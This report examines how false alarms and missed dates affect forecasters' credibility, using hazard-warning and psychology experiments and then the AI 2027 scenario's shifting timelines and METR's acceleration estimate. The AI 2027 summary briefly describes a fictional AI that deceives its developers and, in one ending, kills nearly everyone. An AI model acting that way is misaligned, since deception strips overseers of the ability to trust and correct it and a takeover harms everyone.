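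They also compare how people remembered false alarms and failures to warn. In 1976 and 1977 the authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, and the major eruption they feared never came. People later judged the evacuation justified, although French scientists argued bitterly about it at the time. The failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, at Ontake and at Whakaari drew lasting criticism.

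This compares one false alarm with three disasters in which people died, so the deaths alone could explain the difference. Nobody would have criticised officials for long if Whakaari had erupted on a day with no visitors. But forecasters can't know in advance which missed event will kill people, so the comparison still gives an agency reason to fear failing to warn more than raising a false alarm.

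Many agencies seem to fear false alarms more than missed warnings. Mackie (2016) observes in *'Deaf Ears'* that emergency agencies may delay a flood or bushfire warning, or play down the danger, because they worry that the public will tire of hearing about it. If the cry-wolf effect is as modest as most of the tornado research suggests, those agencies are taking a serious risk with late or weak warnings to prevent a small loss of public attention.

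### How far this applies to technology forecasts

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to technology warnings. The counties in Lim's study averaged about 13 tornado warnings each over five years, all from one agency, so a single false alarm changed the record very little. Suppose a county has had 12 warnings, nine of them false. One more false alarm raises the ratio from 75% to 77%. Even on Trainor's figures, if 90% of people would otherwise have acted on the next warning, about 89.6% still would. The earlier example of when a warning is worth issuing assumed a fall to 80%. But if a technology forecaster has made only one prominent warning and it was false, the ratio is 100%. The loss of trust could then be far larger, and the tornado studies can't show how large.

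Repeated warnings about technology also tend to concern the same event. A false tornado warning is no evidence about whether next month's storm will produce a tornado, and nobody takes it as a sign that tornadoes don't exist. When someone predicts dangerous AI by a certain year and it doesn't come, listeners may reasonably doubt the danger as well as the date. The Dutch officers who heard one date after another for Hitler's invasion were closer to this situation, since each quiet day was some evidence that no attack was coming, though they had no doubt that the German army existed.

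The relief people feel after a false alarm probably doesn't carry over to technology forecasts either. On a scale from 1 to 5, Lim's respondents reported 1.6 points more relief when a tornado warning proved false than while it was in force, and no more anger. Relief makes sense when a storm has passed, but when a technology forecast misses its date, the people who gave the warning usually say that the danger is still coming.

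These studies also did not test whether one speaker's false alarm makes people doubt a rival speaker. They can suggest how far an agency's false alarms reduce trust in that agency, but not whether one AI researcher's false alarm reduces trust in another. This is the largest gap, since people hear about AI from company heads, campaigners, academics and journalists, who often contradict one another.

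False alarms also lower trust in technology warnings, at least when one speaker is repeatedly and visibly wrong. Both the salt experiment and Ripberger's work found lower trust after more false alarms, and there is no obvious reason why technology audiences would be more forgiving. The tornado research also gives good reason to doubt that one false alarm must end a speaker's influence, although the people studied were judging an official agency and could protect themselves easily.

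People probably misjudge the records of technology forecasters too, and may well misjudge them by more. If people can be wrong about the record of their local sirens by nearly 50 percentage points, they are unlikely to have an accurate idea of who predicted what about AI several years ago. A careful forecaster may therefore get little credit for a good record. Wiczorek and Meyer's students made better use of a good alarm only when they were told after each decision whether they had been right. Audiences for forecasts about the distant future rarely get such feedback.

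If the danger is real and the precautions are cheap, missed events would still cause far more harm than false alarms. But the people criticized after the Ruiz and Whakaari eruptions had the job of warning the public. Most people who forecast dangerous technology have no such duty, so they may risk more embarrassment by speaking too early than by keeping quiet.

One volcano in the study, Ruapehu in New Zealand, is more like a rare technological danger. It had only two minor eruptions in the period Ardid and colleagues examined, and nobody was hurt. They calculated that by the end of the period, acting on the alerts had come to cost more than doing nothing. They argue that risk can build up during a long quiet spell, and that the absence of casualties was partly luck. Ski operators who had repeatedly closed their slopes might not be persuaded, though they would at least know that the mountain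 had erupted before.

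## How the wording of a forecast affects credibility after a miss

The tornado studies compared people who had lived through more or fewer false alarms. Psychologists have also run experiments that keep the outcome the same and change only the wording of the forecast. When an improbable event happens, forecasters who gave it a "20%" chance lose less credibility than those who called it "unlikely". But a missed date usually means that an expected event has not happened, and numbers seem to have no advantage in that case.

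### When an unlikely event happens

*When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) reports three online experiments. In the first, people read about an erupting volcano and a volcanologist's estimate of the chance that lava would travel 3.5 km. They rated from 1 to 5 how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how much they trusted the expert's information, and the two ratings were averaged into a credibility score. They then learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km and rated the expert again. The other experiments used a flood and a forest fire.

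| Scenario | People | Wordings | Loss of credibility after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 291 | "Unlikely"; "20% likelihood"; "unlikely (20% likelihood)"; "20% likelihood (unlikely)" | Largest for "unlikely", smallest for the number alone |
| Flood or fire | 243 | "Unlikely"; 20%; 10–30% | Largest for "unlikely", about equal for the other two |
| Flood or fire | 246 | 20%; 15–25%; 10–30% | No significant difference |

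The wording had no reliable effect on credibility before people knew the outcome. Once they knew it, the wording explained about 8% of the variation in lost credibility in the first experiment and 9% in the second, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. It had a larger effect on how correct people thought the forecast had been, explaining 22% and 23% of the variation. Adding a number in brackets after "unlikely" helped little, and an expert who did this still lost significantly more credibility than one who gave only the number.

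Numerical forecasts reduced the loss of credibility after a miss but did not prevent it. Every forecast in the third experiment was numerical, yet people who scored lower on a short maths test cut their ratings of the expert's credibility by 1.07 points after the fire and 0.62 after the flood.

The wording made no clear difference to what people said they would do. When the volcanologist in the story repeated the forecast two years later, participants were somewhat more inclined to evacuate a city 3 km from the volcano than they had been the first time, even though they trusted the expert less. The likely reason is that they had just read that lava could reach the city.

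### Why "unlikely" sounds like "no"

Jenkins and colleagues explain the result by directionality, a term the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen introduced in a 1987 conference talk. Phrases that describe the same probability can differ in directionality. "A small chance" has positive directionality because it draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, while "unlikely" and "doubtful" have negative directionality because they draw attention to the possibility that it won't.

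Researchers can test a phrase's directionality by asking people to finish a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…". In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues gave 481 people in the UK a choice of endings. With "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why there would be no flood, such as the distance from the river, compared with 20% with "there is a small possibility". Yet people took "unlikely" to mean a chance of about 24% on average, slightly higher than the 19% for "a small possibility".

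The same people looked at a graph of sea-level projections and picked a rise that fit the phrase they were given. Of those given "unlikely", 60% picked a rise that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% of those given "a small possibility". Many people seem to use "unlikely" for things they don't expect to happen. If an event described as "unlikely" does happen, the forecast looks like a blunder, even if the forecaster meant a 20% chance.

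Jenkins and Harris (2020), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, tested this explanation with phrases that pointed in opposite directions. In an experiment with 436 people, some read that a flood was "doubtful" or had a "small chance" of happening, and then read that it had happened. Others read that a flood was "not entirely definite" or had a "good chance" of happening, and then read that it had not happened.

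People judged a forecast less correct when its wording emphasized the outcome that didn't occur. But this emphasis affected experts' credibility only for the high-probability phrases. Experts who had said "good chance" lost more credibility than those who had said "not entirely definite". Jenkins and Harris suggest that the effect was weaker for the low-probability phrases because "small chance" can emphasize either outcome, since "chance" suggests that the event may happen and "small" that it may not.

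The high-probability result is closer to a missed date, because the expected event did not happen. But people in pilot studies took "good chance" to mean 80% and "not entirely definite" to mean 70%. Using the invented numbers from earlier, a listener who starts with 50% trust should drop to 18% after a missed 80% forecast and to 25% after a missed 70% one. So some of the harsher judgement of "good chance" may have been reasonable.

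### Where numbers lose their advantage

An earlier experiment by Jenkins, Harris and Lark found no difference between words and numbers when a "likely" event did not happen. The psychologists Robert Collins and David Mandel confirmed this in 2019 in two experiments on investment advice. The experiments had 258 and 601 participants from the United States and Canada. Participants read that a financial adviser had called a large rise in a company's share price "unlikely" or "likely", or had given it a low chance (about 20% or 25%) or a high one (about 70% or 75%). They then read that they had acted on the forecast and the price had risen or fallen substantially.

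| Forecast of a rise | What happened | Which adviser had more credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance | Price rose | The one who gave a number, by 0.96 and 0.80 standard deviations |
| Low chance | Price fell | The one who said "unlikely", by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations |
| High chance | Price rose | No significant difference |
| High chance | Price fell | No significant difference |

The adviser who gave a number did not do better every time, so a simple preference for numbers doesn't explain the results. Collins and Mandel think that people judge the advice they read into a forecast. "Unlikely to rise" sounds more clearly like advice not to buy than "a 20% chance" does, so the adviser who says it gets more blame if the price rises and more credit if it falls. "Likely" and "70%" both sound like advice to buy, so the choice between them hardly matters.

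*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes another case where wording sounded like advice. People read about a patient considering a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". Both phrases stood for a chance of roughly 30% to 35%. Among people given only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

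In their second experiment, Collins and Mandel also checked whether people had read "unlikely" as a much lower chance than 25%, which would have made the forecast more wrong when the price rose. Participants put it at 48% on average. This counts against that explanation, but such a high average suggests that some people misunderstood the question or answered carelessly.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark recommend using numbers for unlikely events wherever possible. Collins and Mandel's results don't clearly support this as a way to protect a forecaster's reputation. A well-calibrated adviser who says "unlikely" about events with a 20% chance will be right four times in five. Based on the first experiment's figures, using the word instead of the number would gain the adviser 0.80 standard deviations of credibility each of those four times and lose 0.96 the other time, an average gain of about 0.45.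 The second experiment's figures, with a 25% chance, give an average gain of about 0.15. But these averages assume that listeners notice every time an unlikely event doesn't happen, and outside an experiment they often won't.

Clarity is a better reason to use numbers. Collins and Mandel advise intelligence analysts and other experts who are supposed to be neutral to give probabilities as numbers, and to state any recommendation openly and separately. Suppose an engineer gives a 5% chance of a flood and recommends sandbags because they are cheap. A dry winter would hardly be evidence against the 5% estimate, and wouldn't show that the sandbags were a mistake.

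### Confidence before and after an error

A forecaster can also gain or lose credibility by sounding certain. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with a chance of a $100 prize for accuracy. A fictional adviser gave them a ten-pound range for each weight and stated a confidence that averaged either 95% or 30%. In the second of their two studies, with 377 people, the adviser was right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. Some people learned after each guess how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and others had to give up a lottery ticket each time to find out. The table gives the adviser's credibility on a scale from 1 to 5 for the first two groups.

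| What people learned | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.54 | 3.20 | +0.34 |
| The adviser was always right | 4.41 | 4.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| The adviser was always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 | −0.59 |

Confidence raised the adviser's score by 0.34 points when nobody could check the advice and lowered it by 0.59 after five visible errors. In the first study, among people who saw the results, confidence raised an accurate adviser's score by 0.33 and lowered an inaccurate adviser's by 0.61. So a confident adviser can lose more from a known bad record than they gain while the record is unknown.

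Someone who confidently predicts a technology for 2040 may have extra influence until then, before a miss can damage their credibility. Among people who never learned the results, those with a confident adviser moved their own guesses 93% of the way towards the advice, compared with 60% for those with a hesitant one. People were also less likely to check a confident adviser. When feedback had to be paid for, 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

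Audiences reward accuracy more clearly than calibration. The hesitant adviser who was always right was badly calibrated, claiming only about 30% confidence, but people found this adviser almost as credible as the confident one who was always right. Among advisers who were always wrong, however, people preferred the one who had admitted to being unsure.

Other studies have had mixed results on how much people use a forecaster's record. Sah and colleagues cite experiments by Tenney and others in which an error badly damaged a confident eyewitness's credibility but did less harm to a hesitant one's. They also cite Price and Stone, who found that people preferred a more confident financial adviser even when past results suggested the confidence was unjustified. Sah and colleagues suspect the record was easier to use in the eyewitness experiments.

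The advisers in the study were always right or always wrong, so participants could judge them after a few photographs. An audience would need dozens of forecasts to recognise someone whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. Few people who predict the arrival of a technology make that many forecasts their audience can check.

### Ranges and dates

Most of these experiments used forecasts of whether a single event would happen, and participants learned the answer within minutes. A forecast of a date, like a forecast of a distance, can be close to the outcome or far from it. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) studied how people judge such forecasts once they know the outcome.

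In one experiment, two geologists predicted how far lava would flow. One gave a range of 25 to 35 km and the other a range of 5 to 55 km. Before the eruption, 88% of the 250 participants thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and 87% thought this geologist used more advanced models. The lava then flowed 45, 55 or 65 km, depending on the version of the experiment. Afterwards, participants thought the geologist with the wide range had been more correct. They judged the wide forecast about as favourably when the lava reached 55 km, the top of its range, as when it stopped at 45 km.

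In a second experiment, 248 people rated forecasts by two geologists of how far floodwater would reach, on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). One geologist gave a 50% chance that it would reach between 4 and 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would reach between 2 and 9 km. The water always stopped outside the narrow range but within the wide one or exactly at its edge. The narrow forecast received an average rating of 3.17 and the wide one 6.06. But a 50% range should miss half the time, and both geologists could have held the same view of the flood.

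If people judge dates the same way, a forecaster who says "2030 to 2035" will seem more expert at first than one who says "2025 to 2060", but more mistaken in 2036 if nothing has happened. The second forecaster benefits only if listeners remember the whole range rather than a single year that a newspaper picked from it, as some newspapers did with AI 2027.

Teigen and colleagues also found that people judged small misses less harshly than large ones. This may not help a forecaster whose predicted date has just passed. Participants knew exactly how far the water had gone, but when a technology fails to arrive by 2035, nobody knows whether it is one year late or will never come, so listeners can't recognize a near miss until the technology arrives.

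Forecasters can also change a date before it passes. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the researcher Charlotte Dries recalls that changes in the evidence and official guidance irritated people during the pandemic, when scientific claims had often left out uncertainty. People might accept a new date more easily if the first one came with a range, but Dries was describing the pandemic, not a test of dated forecasts.

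### "Only the timing was wrong"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts over about two decades and asked many of them afterwards to explain the results. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes several defences that experts used to keep believing in their theories after a forecast failed. The table lists four of these defences, with an assessment of each.

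| Defence | When it is sound | When nothing could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the timing was wrong | There is measurable progress towards the event, and the forecaster lowers the odds or names a new date | Each missed date leads to another, with no point at which the forecaster would give up |
| It almost happened | Independent evidence shows how close it was, such as a narrow vote | Any vaguely similar event counts as a near miss |
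| An outside shock prevented it | The forecaster had said beforehand which conditions the forecast depended on | Any surprise will do as an excuse |
| It was the right mistake to make | The forecaster had said beforehand that the opposite error would be worse | The forecaster would say this however often the forecasts failed |

Tetlock accepted that such defences are sometimes true. But experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had almost been right, while those whose forecasts had come true seldom said they had almost been wrong. If the experts had been weighing luck fairly, both groups should have mentioned it.

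When a forecast's date passes, the defence that only the timing was wrong can be hard to judge. In 1980 Herbert Simon could have used it for his chess prediction, and Paul Ehrlich for the famines he had predicted. Simon would have been right, but famine deaths fell in later decades. The best evidence at the time was the trend, since chess programs were beating increasingly strong players.

A missed date should make listeners trust a forecaster less, even when the forecast allowed for a late arrival. Suppose one theory gives a technology a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 30% chance of arriving later, while under a rival theory it will never arrive. If a listener starts by thinking the two theories equally likely and 2030 passes without the technology, the first theory's probability should fall from 50% to 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23%. The forecaster can fairly point to the 30% chance of a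 late arrival, but saying now that the date never mattered is a new and weaker claim that gives nobody a reason to prepare by any particular year.

None of the experiments described here let the forecaster offer an excuse, so they can't show whether audiences accept this one. Environmentalists and free-market writers still disagree about Ehrlich, which suggests that acceptance depends on what listeners already believed.

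## The AI 2027 forecast and its changing dates

In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said he now expected human-level AI "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Critics took this as an admission that the forecast had failed, although 2027 was still more than a year away. In November 2026 he and his colleagues changed their minds again and predicted that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. That year hasn't started yet, so the forecast can't be judged yet.

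### What the scenario described

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI takes over its programming and then its research. Each version helps build the next one faster. Within 2027 the company goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. China steals one of the models and stays close behind, which makes the Americans afraid to slow down.

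OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them, and the story splits. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and the AI later kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to safer models and humanity survives, but a small group of technology bosses and US officials holds most of the power. AI 2027 states that it recommends neither ending and that its goal is "predictive accuracy". It includes figures for test scores, revenue and computing power so that people can check them.

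### One title, several dates

The year in the title was the single year the authors thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

Scott Alexander, another co-author, explained the choice of 2027 at the launch in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, but they kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" one, which implies about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

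However, the foreword called the scenario "our best guess", and someone who read only that had little reason to expect delays. The authors added a note about modes and medians on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo leads, says it stressed its uncertainty from the start but admits it did not report the old medians very prominently.

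The authors' method may also have made the scenario too fast. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then repeated the process. If a story has six steps, each with a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six, a writer who picks the likelier length for each step will produce a story that lasts 12 months. But there is less than a 5% chance that all six steps will be quick, and the most likely total is 20 months. Authors who notice this can correct for it, and medians later than 2027 were one such correction.

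### How the dates moved

The group has forecast several milestones, and some reports of its changing dates have mixed them up.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
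| AGI, or "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The next table gives median dates for the first and last of these. The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate because the group said only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
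|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. These changes were much smaller than their previous ones, which had mostly moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 implied a median of about 2070, and Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060.

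Part of the 2025 change in dates followed criticism of the model behind them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the "time horizon" of AI, which is the length of task it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. AI 2027 extrapolated this horizon to estimate when AI could do all of a company's programming. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before.

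In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal objected that a curve of this kind shoots up to infinity on almost the same date wherever it starts. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. If full automation requires a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, AI starting from 15 minutes reaches it in about 31 months. Starting from 15 seconds, a horizon 60 times shorter, adds only nine months. With steady five-month doublings, it would add about 30. So the forecast depended heavily on the assumed 10%, and titotal thought there was little evidence for it.

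titotal also showed that a graph the group had shared did not match its model, and the authors have since acknowledged an error in it. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model. He had already allowed for mistakes of this kind. In April 2025 the model's two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be missing something.

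The dates then began to move earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that the time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. Based on measurements, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, a judgement he made because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

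In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was already making them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) combined this method with two others in a fuller model.

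The AI Futures Project also clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as they technically can. Before then, some authors had assumed this and others had not thought much about it. Some of the difference between the early and later dates may therefore come from differences in what the authors were forecasting.

### The winter headlines

The press reported the later dates in the winter of 2025–26. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". *Inc.* wrongly told readers that the expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. In the scenario, that happens in 2030, and only in one of the endings.

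The mix-up of modes and medians made the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast look about a year longer than it was. Several papers also attributed the date on the group's website to Kokotajlo, but the site then defaulted to Lifland's settings, which gave later dates. The group has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

Others complained about the title. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, thought the authors should have renamed "AI 2027" once they expected AGI around 2030, and Gary Marcus also objected to the name. The complaint was reasonable, because a title reaches many more people than a foreword does, and by then the authors themselves thought events were running behind the scenario. But a new title would have made it harder to see what they had originally predicted. In a note added in November 2025, they kept the old date visible and told readers that the medians were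 later, though the note would have been more useful in April.

The headlines and complaints were about a changed forecast, not a missed date, since 2027 had not arrived. The authors had revised the forecast as evidence came in, as forecasters should. Keeping quiet until the end of 2027 would have spared them a winter of embarrassment but left readers with dates the authors no longer believed.

### Grading the scenario

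In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures with events in February 2026. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, an event the scenario places 20 months after publication would happen about 31 months after it. The rise from automated programming to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

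The results behind the average varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The authors had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research, so they judged events to be behind schedule on that measure.

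They later raised the overall figure to about 75% as more data came in, and in August 2026 gave a range of 70% to 90%. The rise may partly reflect a change of method, because the August grading left out old predictions such as the mid-2025 test scores, including the SWE-bench miss. The authors also conceded that their story for mid-2026, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, looked like "more of a miss". They had seen no sign of such a merger.

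The two forecasters had an interest in the result when they graded themselves, though they published their spreadsheet. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, rated the forecast more favorably than they did. It put progress in September 2025 about one month behind the scenario, because events predicted for the first five months had taken six, or 83% of the predicted pace. But it covered only the earliest predictions, which its author considered the easiest to verify. The riskiest claims in a scenario of this kind are about the end of the period, and the grading couldn't test those.

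### METR's estimate

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A small METR team had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

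The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the index had been rising by about 15 points a year but has risen by about 29 a year since October 2025, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

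The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. It is also weak evidence about messier work that has no clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR stated its overall conclusions freely, but acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible reading.

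### An error in the other direction

Five days later, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72. The 1.7 estimate put the speed-up from AI about five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, the group had graded the same aspect of the forecast as behind schedule.

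Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three authors', their August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. If METR was right, the group had made a forecasting error, this time by predicting too little progress instead of too much. With a well-calibrated model, a surprise this large should occur in about one of every 25 such forecasts, but this one came less than three months after the forecast.

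Kokotajlo had felt slightly more confident in August because three methods of dating the Automated Coder gave nearly the same answer. Their agreement turned out to be little protection against error, perhaps because the same authors had chosen the settings for all three and had underestimated the same thing each time.

The surprise could also mean that METR's estimate is too high. A different choice of data gives the lower figure of 1.4, which would put AI's share of the speed-up at about 1.3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the lower result would hardly have surprised him.

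The group concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so he brought his forecast forward by about a year. Lifland changed his mind more, since in August he had given even the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, only a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030.

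To reach the new date, the authors used several simple extrapolations and a version of their model that kept only the runs matching METR's estimate. Most of the results fell in 2027. The main exception was mid-2028, which was based on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Most of the results rely on data from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent of one another. The authors published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and could not say with confidence why the August model had been wrong.

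They called the post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title suggests a return to their original forecast, but the new one is bolder. In April 2025 they thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but both medians for AGI were later. Now they give AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so at least one of them seems to think it more likely than not. They had spent the winter explaining that 2027 had never been a confident prediction, and the new title could revive that misunderstanding.

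### What the title gained and cost

The name "AI 2027" is short and alarming, which probably helped the scenario reach people who would never open a forecasting model. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it. The vivid story also helped, as did the fact that Kokotajlo was already known for leaving OpenAI over its approach to safety. But a year in the title also gives newspapers a simple follow-up story whenever the authors change their forecast, and *The Guardian* would have had much less to report if the title had not included one.

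No survey compares how much people trusted the authors before and after the winter headlines, so any loss of credibility is hard to measure. The best-known complaints came from people who were already skeptical of the forecast, such as Marcus, who had doubted for years that current methods would soon produce AGI. Readers who had believed the scenario and then felt misled would be better evidence of lost credibility, but they are harder to find.

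The response to the November forecast suggests that at least the people who follow AI closely were still willing to listen to its authors. On 15 November, the day after joining a protest, the blogger jefftk (2026) cited the new date in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one reason to call the AI companies irresponsible. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of Defense One, a military news site, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

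Much of this attention may have been due to METR, which had no failed date of its own. A forecaster whose record is in doubt can still persuade people by citing someone else's measurements. AP (2026) had already reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, wrote about it four days before the group's update, with comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly when AI doubles the fastest earlier pace.

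Some readers who took the update seriously still rejected its date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that anyone who changed their mind because of METR should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. He wrote, "Past predictive failures are not what is important. What matters is what happens next." That is sound advice for someone deciding how to prepare, but people who can't judge the evidence themselves have to decide whom to believe, and a forecaster's past failures are among the few things they can use to decide.

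The group's two forecasts for 2027 put different amounts of trust at risk. Under the invented numbers from the first section, a listener's trust should fall only from 50% to about 47% if events fall behind a scenario they had a 20% chance of keeping up with. If the November forecast means a 60% chance, and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, trust should fall from 50% to about 31%. If the companies deliberately slow down first, the year will not test the November forecast.

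## Whether missed AI dates have weakened AI risk warnings

The AI 2027 forecast can't fail before the end of 2027, but the dates for other well-known AI predictions have already passed. Geoffrey Hinton was wrong about radiologists, Elon Musk about when AI would be smarter than any person, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, about how soon AI would write most code. Sceptics use such failures to dismiss warnings about AI. People who warn of an AI catastrophe still got a wide hearing in 2026, though they might have got a better one without these failures.

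### Promises that missed their dates

At a Toronto conference in 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten. By 2026 the United States had about 10% more active radiologists than a decade earlier, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

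The economist Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training people. The prediction was partly right. AI programs can answer narrow questions, such as whether a chest scan shows lumps in the lungs, but most handle only one question each. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even part of a day's work. The advice was worse, because diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time.

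Hinton conceded in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes his prediction, but his advice was about the whole profession. One radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of replacement may discourage medical students from entering a field already short of doctors.

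Musk's forecast is easier to judge. In April 2024 he guessed that AI smarter than any one human would arrive "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024). In the same interview he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024). The later of these deadlines was April 2026. In January 2026 he still described such AI as yet to come, saying it might arrive by the end of the year, and no later than 2027 (Lokmat Times, *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively*).

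### Amodei and AI-written code

In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code, a claim people often quote without the "may".

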